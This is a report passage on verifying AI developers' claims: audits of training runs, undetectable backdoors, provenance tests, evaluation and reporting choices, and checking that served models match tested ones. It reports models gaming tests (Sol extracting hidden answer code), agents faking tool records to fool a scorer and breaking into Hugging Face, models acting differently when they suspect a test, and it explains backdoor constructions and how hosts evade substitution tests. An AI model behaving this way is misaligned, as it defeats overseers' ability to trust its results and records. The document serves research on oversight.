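An auditor can detect small additions only if repeating honest training gives exactly the same weights, because then any difference is suspicious. Ordinary training doesn't reproduce weights exactly, mainly because of how computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 equals 0, because the computer rounds 100,000,001 to 100,000,000. If the computer subtracts first, 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) equals 1. The order of a sum therefore affects the answer. Graphics processors split long sums into thousands of parts, and different types of chip combine those parts in different orders. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), these small discrepancies can accumulate over a training run until the weights and the model's predictions differ.

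Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it gives the same result, down to the last bit, on different kinds of machine. Most AI software has a setting for determinism, but an outside auditor with different processors needs reproducibility. Rounding is one obstacle. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed and treat numbers very close to zero differently, and the order of the data can depend on how many machines share the work.

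Gensyn, the company where Donaghy and colleagues work, fixed all these orders in advance and trained a language model with 1.6 billion parameters under them. It published the training data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can repeat a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result exactly. No single volunteer could repeat the whole run, so the company wants many people to check different steps until every step has been checked. A single unchecked step could contain all 250 poisoned documents, because each step takes in 4.7 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads), about ten times the documents' combined length.

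Training this way was about five times slower than with standard optimized software on the same 48 processors. Donaghy and colleagues say the slowdown limited how much data they could use, and that the model trails on standard tests as a result. A fivefold slowdown might be bearable for a small research model but would be very hard to justify for a leading commercial one, and few commercial developers would publish all their data. Gensyn also owns the library that makes the steps repeatable and describes it as proprietary. An auditor who uses it therefore trusts Gensyn's software to check Gensyn's training, which is the difficulty Thompson described.

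### The newer schemes

More recent research tries to reduce the effort or disclosure that checking requires. Xia and colleagues have the company that does the fine-tuning seal its records and checkpoints before the auditor draws the steps to check, so the company can't know in advance which steps it could safely falsify. In separate experiments, Xia and colleagues repeated 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the results matched bit for bit.

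They also tried concentrating the audit on steps with unusual statistics, which worked for some kinds of cheating but not others. In runs of 200 steps, the unusual group contained 9 of the 15 steps in which they had altered the learning rate (which sets the size of the shifts), but only 1 of the 15 in which they had skipped the update. In the learning-rate cases, the targeted audit took 49% or 67% less time than one that chose steps evenly. In a case where none of the skipped updates fell in the unusual group, it took 38% longer. An auditor doesn't know in advance which kind of cheating to expect, so they can't count on the savings. The design also doesn't cover harmful data that the client declared openly, or collusion between the company and the auditor.

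*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes that the developer produce the evidence during training. The software fingerprints the weights before and after every step by multiplying them with a fixed set of vectors and hashing the result. It also repeats about 1% of the steps as a spot check. Anyone who alters the weights between steps without changing the fingerprint has to change a great many of them, which makes the tampering easier to catch in other ways. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, the method slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19. It caught added data with near certainty at the levels other studies have found effective for poisoning, including additions that Choi and colleagues' memory test missed.

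The fast version, however, depends on a small program that runs on the developer's own machine and signs the records. Liu and Sharma disguise the program's code and assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour or extract its secrets. This is a strong assumption, because the developer owns the machine and has time to study the program. If it fails, the developer alone can again defeat the check.

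Others have gone back to accepting small differences. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact repetition as difficult to deploy in fast commercial training, so it compares the direction and size of the weight changes and allows for normal numerical noise. This may be the realistic choice for large models, but forgers exploited the tolerance in proof-of-learning. Zero-knowledge proofs, which *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies to training, could in principle let a developer prove that it followed the declared procedure without revealing the data. They still require a lot of computation, and a later section covers them and secure hardware.

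### Inspecting the finished model

An evaluator who finds the history too hard to check might instead search M's weights for hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical search can succeed. The proof concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, such as loan applications to approve or refuse. In the paper's scenario, a customer pays a dishonest company to train one.

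"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" describes two ways to hide a backdoor in a model, which rest on different assumptions. The first works for any classifier and needs only a secure digital signature scheme. A dishonest company that trains the model adds a hidden check, which treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model changes its answer. Only the company has the private key, so only it can make the small changes to a loan application that turn a refusal into an approval. Anyone else would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the model misbehaves. The backdoor therefore defeats an evaluator who can only query the model, but someone who could read the model's internals might notice the signature check.

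The second construction hides a backdoor even from an evaluator who has all the weights and training data. It works only for certain simple models, in which the company draws a large set of random numbers at the start and then trains on top of them. A dishonest company draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling the patterned numbers from ordinary ones is as hard as solving mathematical problems that experts believe no efficient program can solve. One of these is related to the problems behind some modern encryption. If the experts are right, no feasible inspection can tell whether the model has a backdoor noticeably better than guessing.

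Both results allow for some backdoors to be detected. Clumsy ones may well show up in tests, and the second proof doesn't extend to large language models like M. But an evaluator who inspects M's weights and finds no backdoor hasn't proved that M has none. A method that could prove this for models in general would have to work even in the cases where Goldwasser and colleagues showed that no method can.

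The second construction is also a problem for anyone who relies on repeating the training. The dishonest company tampers only with the random numbers and then trains honestly, so an auditor who starts from the same numbers will get the same backdoored model and find no discrepancy. The remedy is to take the choice of random numbers away from the developer. The scheme of Choi and colleagues mostly does this by deriving the numbers from a hash of the dataset and leaving the developer only a short number to choose.

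### Testing whether one model descends from another

Finished weights can give good evidence about one item in the record, the starting model. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, by Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), presents a test of whether two models began from separate random weights. The order of the units inside a model is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change what the model does. If one model descends from the other, unit 57 in one will usually still resemble unit 57 in the other more than it resembles other units. Unrelated models should show no such pattern. The test compares how well the units match in their actual order with how well they match after random shuffling.

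This gives an exact false-positive rate. An evaluator who declares two models related only when the p-value is below 0.001 will wrongly flag at most one unrelated pair in a thousand, if the assumptions about training hold. Zhu and colleagues tried the method on all 210 pairs of 21 published models and correctly identified the related ones. A developer could shuffle M's units before release to hide its ancestry. For this case, Zhu and colleagues devised a second test, which first works out which units correspond. This test has no exact error rate, but it reliably separated related from unrelated models in their experiments.

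Both tests need the weights. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text. It relies on a longer-lasting form of the memory effect, in which models tend to remember text from late in training better than text from early on. If M tends to give higher probabilities to documents from late in another model's training run than to early ones, it probably descends from that model. In tests on more than 40 fine-tuned versions of openly published models, the chance of so strong a pattern arising by accident was at most about one in 100 million in all but six cases. The tester has to know the order of the suspected parent's training data, which most companies keep secret.

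A negative result is weaker evidence. If the developer started M from fresh random weights but trained it on another model's answers, M could learn that model's behavior and still appear unrelated to it in the weight tests.

### History and behaviour

If M's developer did everything these schemes require, and auditors repeated every step and found no discrepancy, evaluators could better judge whether M had seen the test questions in advance. Liu and Sharma designed their records so that a verifier can check whether a given piece of text was in the training data. The verifier needs access to at least the model's weights, so M's buyer would have to leave this check to an evaluator. The check also relies on matching text, so it could miss a reworded question. The records would also help evaluators decide what to examine. Choi and colleagues point out that an auditor who knows that a model was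 trained on texts about breaking into computers can concentrate on that ability.

The record still wouldn't contain the compliance rate. A developer who knows every document and setting in a training run may be unable to work out how often the finished model will refuse. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not remove a model's biases, though it shows exactly what data could have caused them. To find out whether M complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in T, somebody has to send M those requests and count how often it complies.

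## What must be taken on faith in a developer's own test results?

To measure how often M complies with harmful requests, the developer's software sends it the 1,000 requests in T and saves a transcript of each exchange, including any reasoning or tool use before M's answer. A grader marks each transcript as a refusal or a compliance, and somebody calculates the percentage of compliances and writes it into the system card. The developer decides which version of M to test, with which safeguards, how hard to try to get it to comply, what counts as compliance, and which runs to report. Honest developers could make these choices differently and get quite different percentages.

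### Setting up the test

If the system card gives just the product name, a reader can't tell whether the developer tested M-3 or an earlier snapshot.

Whether the safeguards should be on during a test depends on the claim being tested. Testers who want to know what a model can do have good reason to switch its filters off, because a filter would hide the ability. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking ability. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was on sale to the public with filters against hacking requests, but they were deliberately off for the test. A result from such a test describes the model's abilities, not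 what an ordinary customer could get from the service. M's announced figure has the opposite limit, because it doesn't describe M once somebody has got past the filter.

Testers also choose how much effort to put into drawing out a behaviour, which researchers call elicitation. They can send a request once or many times, reword it, or give the model better tools. Suppose that M has a 0.8% chance of complying each time somebody sends it a request from T. A user who sends the same request ten times then gets at least one harmful answer with probability

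1 − (1 − 0.008)^10 ≈ 7.7%

The real figure would probably be lower, because a few easy requests would account for many of the successes. But a developer could honestly describe the same model with either "fewer than 1%" or "about 7%". The developer also has little commercial reason to try hard for a high score when a low one is reassuring.

### Deciding what counts

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, reported an unusually clear case of a result that depended on the scoring rule. It was measuring GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

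METR normally scores an attempt as a failure if the model cheated, which gave Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Scoring those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models, partly because of the long-term trend and partly because of other test scores OpenAI had shared, so the outside evaluation relied to some extent on the developer's figures.

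Even when cheating counts as failure, the results can be wrong, because somebody has to detect the cheating, and any cheating that goes unnoticed is scored as a success. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Partial answers pose the equivalent problem for M, which may refuse in its first sentence and then supply half of what the user wanted. If M fully complied with 8 requests in T and partly complied with another 30, its compliance rate is 0.8% or 3.8%, depending on whether partial compliance counts. Either rule could be reasonable, but a developer who chooses after seeing both results would be tempted to pick the one that makes M look safer. METR avoided this problem by keeping to its usual method and publishing the alternatives.

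### Choosing which runs to report

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented selective reporting on Chatbot Arena, a popular website that ranks AI models. Visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed models, and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. Using records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models, Singh and colleagues found that the site had an unstated policy of letting a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models, Meta had 27 private versions on the site in a single month.

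Picking the best of 27 versions is ordinary product development, but the winner's score is probably too high. Each score reflects the version's quality plus some luck in who voted, and the highest-scoring version probably had good luck as well as good quality. To get a fair score, the company would have to test the winner again and publish that result whatever it was.

The same effect could make M's claim pass. Suppose that M's true compliance rate is 1.2%, so the claim of "fewer than 1%" is false. A single run on 1,000 fresh requests still has about a 24% chance of giving a figure below 1%. If the developer does three runs and reports the lowest figure, that chance rises to about 56%, and with ten runs it is about 94%. Every transcript from the reported run would be genuine, and an evaluator who counted the compliant responses again would get the same figure.

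Private testing on Chatbot Arena also gave companies data on what its visitors ask and prefer. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related set of questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. So M's score on T could mislead even if the developer had trained M only on requests similar to those in T, and not on T itself.

Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the leaderboard. Cohere began looking into the matter because it thought the site was showing its model too rarely. That is a reason to read the paper's complaints about unfair treatment with some care, though the count of Meta's versions doesn't depend on Cohere's opinion. The authors could make that count only because the contests took place on a website Meta didn't run. When a developer tests a model on its own computers,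 no outsider has records of the runs it left out.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish every score permanently and limit private versions to, for example, three at a time per company. A developer could do something similar by announcing in advance how many runs it will do and then publishing all the results, but readers would still have to trust it not to do extra runs.

### When the model recognises the test

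When a tool on the list is an AI model, it is better to list both the model and the company that trained it than to replace the model with the company. The company can't fully predict how the model will behave, so it may honestly report a result that the model's behaviour has made misleading.

M belongs on the list if it behaves differently when a request looks like a test question. Suppose that M always refuses such requests and complies with 4% of the others. If 80% of the requests in T look like test questions, M will comply with 0.8% of all the requests in T. Even if the developer, evaluator and grading company all did their jobs perfectly, real users would get harmful answers at five times the rate implied by the card. In the terms of the earlier table, {M} is a failure set with one member.

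There is some evidence that models do this. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to read and reason about rules against "scheming" before acting. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that the model's developers don't want. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions in their tests then fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. But the share of cases in which the models wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5% in o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% in o4-mini. When the researchers inserted such remarks into the models' reasoning or removed them, the rate of covert actions changed, so part of the improvement was probably a reaction to being tested.

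*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on the same research, compares an early and a late checkpoint from a training run of a larger experimental model. The model showed awareness of being tested in 2% of cases at the early checkpoint and 20.6% at the late one. The run included no safety training, so the increase wasn't a side effect of teaching the model to follow rules. Because this is only one run, 20.6% can't be taken as the rate for models in general, and it counts only the suspicions the model wrote down. By March 2026, though, awareness of being tested had already influenced the results of tests like these, according to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026).

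METR found Sol's open cheating partly reassuring, because OpenAI had caught and reported such behaviour and might catch worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR doubts that anyone could determine whether it had by testing the model before release without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

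A model that can run software may even alter the record of its own test. During the Hugging Face incident, agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts, and some looked for ways to fool it. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those they had, in which an agent had faked part of the record of what its tools did. The examples they found were all small trials and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. So even a complete set of raw transcripts is not always accurate.

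### AI models as graders and analysts

Developers increasingly use AI models to grade results because people can't read them all. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, measures how much of the company's own AI research its model Claude does. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* explains that the index uses a scale developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude "leads" work when it can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of such work rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work. If Claude tends to rate AI contributions too generously, the index will be too high even if every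 employee is careful.

A small amount of arithmetic shows how much a poor grader could distort M's figure. If the true compliance rate is *p*, the grader recognises a share *s* of the compliances, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the refusals, then

reported rate = s × p + f × (1 − p)

With *p* = 2%, *s* = 40% and *f* = 0, the reported rate is 0.8%. M complied 20 times, and the grader missed 12 of them. A person could look for these mistakes by rereading some of the 992 transcripts marked as refusals. A random sample of 50 would have about a 46% chance of including at least one mistake, and a sample of 200 about a 93% chance. The developer could check its grader this way with a few days' work and publish the sample size and the number of errors.

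Comparing a grader with a record that doesn't depend on a model is better still. When Anthropic had a model classify sessions of its programming tool, Claude Code, it compared the labels with automatic logs of whether any lines of code had changed. The logs showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions that the model had labelled as creating or modifying code. No similar log exists for whether an answer would help a criminal, so any check of M's graders would have to rely on human judgement.

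Models also search and analyze records that are too long for people to read. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident, many of them millions of tokens long. They write that they "heavily delegated our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the three investigators could check only parts of it.

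The investigators describe several ways their AI agents may have misled them. The agents made errors that the investigators took some time to find, and probably others that they never found. The agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, so their summaries may have been too charitable. They may also have lied. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that had taken part in the attack, and although the investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, they weren't confident that they would have. They still think they were right to use AI, because they couldn't have examined so much data in the time without it.

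The same thing happens on a smaller scale in ordinary work. Kwa (2026), a METR note estimating how much AI speeds up researchers at Anthropic, opens by stating that Claude, Anthropic's own model, checked the mathematics but no second person did. Any reader can find an algebra error fairly easily, so the risk seems small, and readers at least know about it.

### What developers can say for themselves

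Developers know their systems better than anyone else. M's developer can see which requests nearly succeeded and which filter stopped them, and it can repeat a test overnight. An outsider with a week of access would probably produce a cruder measurement. Developers have also published many unflattering findings. OpenAI warned that its scheming results might have been distorted by the models' awareness of being tested, and that those results relied on reading and trusting the models' written reasoning. The Business Times reports that in September 2026 OpenAI also disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning model behaviour and promised regular reports.

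Developers sometimes correct these documents after publication. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has a public change log, which lets readers see whether a claim has changed. Outside criticism led to a revision of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) found that the report's section on automated AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. The section cited a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes that METR expected Anthropic to make in response.

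These are good reasons to take a developer's report seriously, but a correction usually requires someone outside the company to have seen enough to object. People can also dispute a report's verdict while accepting its figures. For Anthropic's next risk report, in August, METR saw a private version and much other unpublished data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A reader who sees only the sentence "the model did not reach the threshold" can't tell how close the decision was.

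### What a good report can settle

A reader can check some of these choices from the report alone, if the developer describes them. The reader can see whether the tested settings match the service on sale, whether the scoring rule is sensible, and whether the figures add up. Somebody has to look at the transcripts and computer logs of the test runs to find out whether the developer did what it describes.

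| Choice | What a reader can judge from a good report | What needs transcripts or other records |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Whether the named snapshot is the one on sale | Whether the tests really ran on it |
| Safeguards | Whether each result is with filters on or off | Whether the filters worked as described during the test |
| Effort | Number of attempts, tools and time allowed | Whether the testers made obvious mistakes |
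| Scoring | The rule, with examples, and results under other rules | Whether the grader applied the rule correctly |
| Runs | How many runs there were, and the result of each | Whether the list is complete, which only full logs of all runs can show |
| Test recognition | How often the model wrote that it suspected a test | What the model wrote in each case; unwritten suspicion may appear nowhere |

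Two proposals from 2025 would make the middle column easier to fill in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help somebody make chemical or biological weapons. It contains 28 criteria in six categories, with examples of good reporting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it because existing reports often gave outsiders too little information to judge the quality of a test. Developers can use it as a checklist when writing reports, and readers can use it to grade them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied it to three reports on leading models from the spring of 2025. It also notes that several developers already share many details with selected bodies such as national AI safety institutes, so at least some of the information missing from public reports already exists in writing.

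*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist for recording the circumstances of any type of evaluation. Those circumstances can affect how much weight the evaluation deserves. METR's post on Sol contains much of what the checklist might cover. It lists the versions and materials that OpenAI supplied, and it discloses that OpenAI had to approve the text before publication.

Both checklists make omissions easier to see. If M's developer left the number of runs blank, a buyer would know to ask about it. But if the developer did ten runs and wrote "one", or entered 8 compliances when there were 80, the form would look complete.

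## Is the model being served the one that was tested?

A customer's software usually reaches M through an API, a connection that carries requests to the host's servers and returns the answers. Each request names a model, but the host decides which model runs under that name, and the customer sees only the text that comes back. M's system card therefore describes the product only if the host serves M-3 as tested. To confirm that, an outsider needs a chain of custody, which is an externally checkable link between the model that was evaluated and the one the host serves.

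### What can change behind a name

Many model names are aliases that a company periodically points to a newer snapshot. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) counts ten documented releases in nineteen months behind "deepseek-chat", a name used by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The paper calls an undisclosed change silent if it materially affects what users experience. DeepSeek published release notes, so customers who read them could follow the changes.

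A host can also run the same snapshot differently. It might quantize the model, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory and computing time but slightly changes the weights. The host might also replace the system prompt, loosen a filter, give the model new tools, or route some requests to a different model. The developer's own chatbot may run with a different prompt and filters from the API, although both carry the same product name.

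What users get can differ from what was tested even when the company's leaders have no bad intentions. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) cites three incidents in 2025 in which users of the social network X got a version of the chatbot Grok with an altered system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a bad update for the third.

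### An honest error

In August 2025, users began to complain that Anthropic's model Claude was giving worse answers than usual. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the worse answers to three separate faults in the systems that run the model.

From 5 August, some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 were misrouted to servers configured for a coming feature, which would let the model read up to a million tokens at once. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load across servers increased the misrouting, which reached 16% of requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Once a user's request had gone to a wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some users had far more trouble than others.

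The second fault was a configuration error on 25 August, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from new code for choosing the next token, which exposed a hidden compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration. Like the sabotage in Thompson's compiler, this accidental bug was hard to catch. It appeared or disappeared depending on what other operations ran nearby and whether engineers had debugging tools on.

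For a few weeks, the quality of "Claude Sonnet 4" depended on where a customer bought it, because customers of other hosts were mostly unaffected. The misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's, and the other two faults didn't reach either service.

Anthropic took weeks to find the causes. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. It has promised to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. It also states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, a claim readers have to take on trust.

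The developer in this case had every reason to find the problem and full access to its own machines, yet its users noticed it first. M's buyer can't count on users to notice when a safety claim stops being true. People notice stray Thai characters and broken code, but hardly any customers send M harmful requests, so few would notice if the rate at which it complies with them rose from 0.8% to 2%.

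### What outsiders can confirm

Abraham and Bucknall wanted to know whether any company offers a complete chain of custody. They examined nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts that serve models from several developers (Amazon's Bedrock, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate).

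The researchers answered 29 questions about each developer, using only public documents and ordinary API access. The questions included whether a customer can lock in an exact version of a model and whether the company announces changes in behaviour. Four more questions applied only to hosts. One rater did all the scoring, and a co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. When every company scored zero on a question, the researchers looked for a counterexample before accepting the result.

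The developers averaged 16.4 points out of 37, with scores ranging from 8 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the totals.

| What an outsider can find | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety results in numbers | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented way to fix an exact snapshot | 5 |
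| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that names the exact snapshot tested | 1, in part |
| A way to confirm that the served model is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's GPT-5 is one of the best-documented models in the sample, with a forty-page system card that reports many safety scores. The card calls the tested systems "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated snapshots, such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card doesn't specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor who wanted to repeat the tests wouldn't know which one to request.

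Anthropic comes closest to naming the tested snapshot. The system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released version, and customers can request that version by a fixed name. However, some dangerous-capability figures are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some with safeguards removed, so they don't describe the released version.

Even a precise model name would leave the largest gap in verification, because the name an API returns with its answer is only the company's own label. Abraham and Bucknall found no public way to check, for any of the nine developers, that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the label match those that were tested.

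Buying a model through a separate host adds further differences. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon listed the model's end date as 10 September. Microsoft switches on content filters by default that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so customers of the two may see different refusals from the same GPT-5 snapshot. Of seven hosts, only Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model. It serves OpenAI's openly published model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision.

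Companies could make it clearer which version of a model they are serving, as the commercial service Replicate already does. It identifies each version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available, so an evaluator can record the hash during a test and a customer can request exactly that version months later. This avoids the ambiguity in the GPT-5 card. The customer must still trust Replicate to run the version it names, because nobody outside the company can compute the hash of what is on its servers.

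Nobody independently scored the companies in the study a second time, so another rater might have given somewhat different totals. The paper gives the number of developers that document changes in a model's behaviour as four in one place and three in another. Meta's API was hard to access for part of the study, which may have lowered Meta's score. A low score shows only that outsiders can't see something, not that the company is careless or dishonest. The zero in the last row of the table is probably the most reliable result, since a single counterexample would have refuted it and the researchers searched for one.

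### Comparing answers

An outsider who can't inspect the servers can still study the model's answers. A language model gives each possible next token a probability and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. M-3 may therefore answer the same request differently each time, so one odd answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. But a tester can send the same request many times and estimate how often M-3 gives each answer.

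The tester needs one set of answers known to come from M-3, called the reference, and another from the service. The tester then uses a statistical test to calculate how often a difference at least as large as the observed one would arise by chance if both sets came from the same model. Testers normally set the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5% or 1%. The test's power is the share of real changes it detects.

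*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test simple enough to work through by hand. When the randomness is set as low as possible, a model begins its answer to most prompts with the same word every time. On a few prompts, two words are tied as the most likely first word, and the model still alternates between them. Even a tiny change in the weights can break such a tie, so these prompts are very sensitive to changes in the model.

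Suppose that, on one such prompt, M-3 begins with "The" half the time and "A" the other half. While testing M-3, the evaluator collected 50 answers and saw both words. The buyer now collects *n* answers from the host and raises the alarm if only one of the words appears. If the host is still serving M-3, the probability of a false alarm is

2 × (1/2)^n

because either word could come up every time. That is 25% with three answers and about 0.2% with ten. If the host has changed the model and broken the tie, only one word ever appears, and the buyer catches it.

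The more often a buyer runs the check, the more likely a false alarm becomes. A buyer who ran the ten-answer check every day for a year would have about a 51% chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty answers a day, the chance over the year falls to about 0.07%. These figures hold only if the tie is exact. If M-3 begins with "The" 90% of the time, ten answers from an honest host will all begin with "The" about 35% of the time.

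What the test can show depends on who supplied the reference answers. If the buyer collected them from the host, the test can only detect changes since then, so it would miss a host that had served the wrong snapshot from the start. For a model with published weights, anyone can produce reference answers on their own machine. M's weights are secret, so the answers have to come from the developer or from an evaluator who had access before release. An evaluator who saved some answers could also help expose the trick described earlier, in which the developer gives the evaluator a better-behaved snapshot than the one on sale.

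### What the tests have found

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole passages instead of first words. They score the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then calculate

difference = (average similarity within the reference) + (average similarity within the service's answers) − 2 × (average similarity between the two groups)

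If both groups of answers come from the same model, answers from different groups are about as similar as answers from the same group, and the result is close to zero. To judge whether a result is too large to be chance, the tester pools the answers, then repeatedly splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a difference at least as large as the real one, the tester reports that the models differ, which keeps false alarms to about 5%.

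In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. Fine-tuning a model on code changed its continuations of Wikipedia articles enough for the test to detect.

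In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues ran the test on 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model offered by one host) for four of Meta's Llama models, whose weights are public. They accepted either of two common precisions as faithful and set the false-alarm rate at 1%. The test still flagged 11 of the 31, at a cost of less than a dollar each. One flagged service was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the hosts whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that he did the work in his role at Stanford.

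The test detects only that the answers differ, so a flagged endpoint is not necessarily worse or less safe. The cause could be anything from deliberate cost-cutting to an incorrectly implemented setting. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed optimizations that would affect the answers.

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, using the token probabilities that some APIs return along with the text. The method can detect a single step of fine-tuning and would cost about 14 cents a year per endpoint at typical prices. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights, where customers might expect the most stability. They had no independent record to check these against, so they wrote to some of the companies. Two didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius declined to share details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

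The test with tied words needs only text. Over 23 days, it found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of them, in which the company redirected requests for the small model Mistral 7B to a different model with twice as many parameters. A customer who never read the log would have kept requesting Mistral 7B without knowing that another model was answering.

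The worst results come from resellers, which pass customers' requests on to other companies' models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes substitution as widespread among the unofficial resellers it audited. *KBF* (2026) presents a test for such services that uses a model's consistent factual errors, comparing the reseller's answers with the official API's. The test caught all 155 of the substitutions tried and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself, but 16 comparisons are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

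### How a host can escape detection

These tests work best when the host isn't trying to deceive anyone. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) studied deceptive hosts in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*

A dishonest host can make substitution harder to detect by replacing only some of the answers. In Gao and colleagues' test, the expected difference shrinks with the square of the share replaced, so replacing 20% of answers leaves only 4% of the difference. A tester would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect it as reliably. When Cai and colleagues mixed in 20% of answers from an 8-bit version of the same model, the test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version, so the 77.4% figure doesn't hold in general.

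A small share can still make a safety claim false. If M-3 complies with 0.8% of harmful requests, and the host sends a fifth of all requests to a cheaper model that complies with 5%, customers get harmful answers at a rate of

0.8 × 0.8% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.64%

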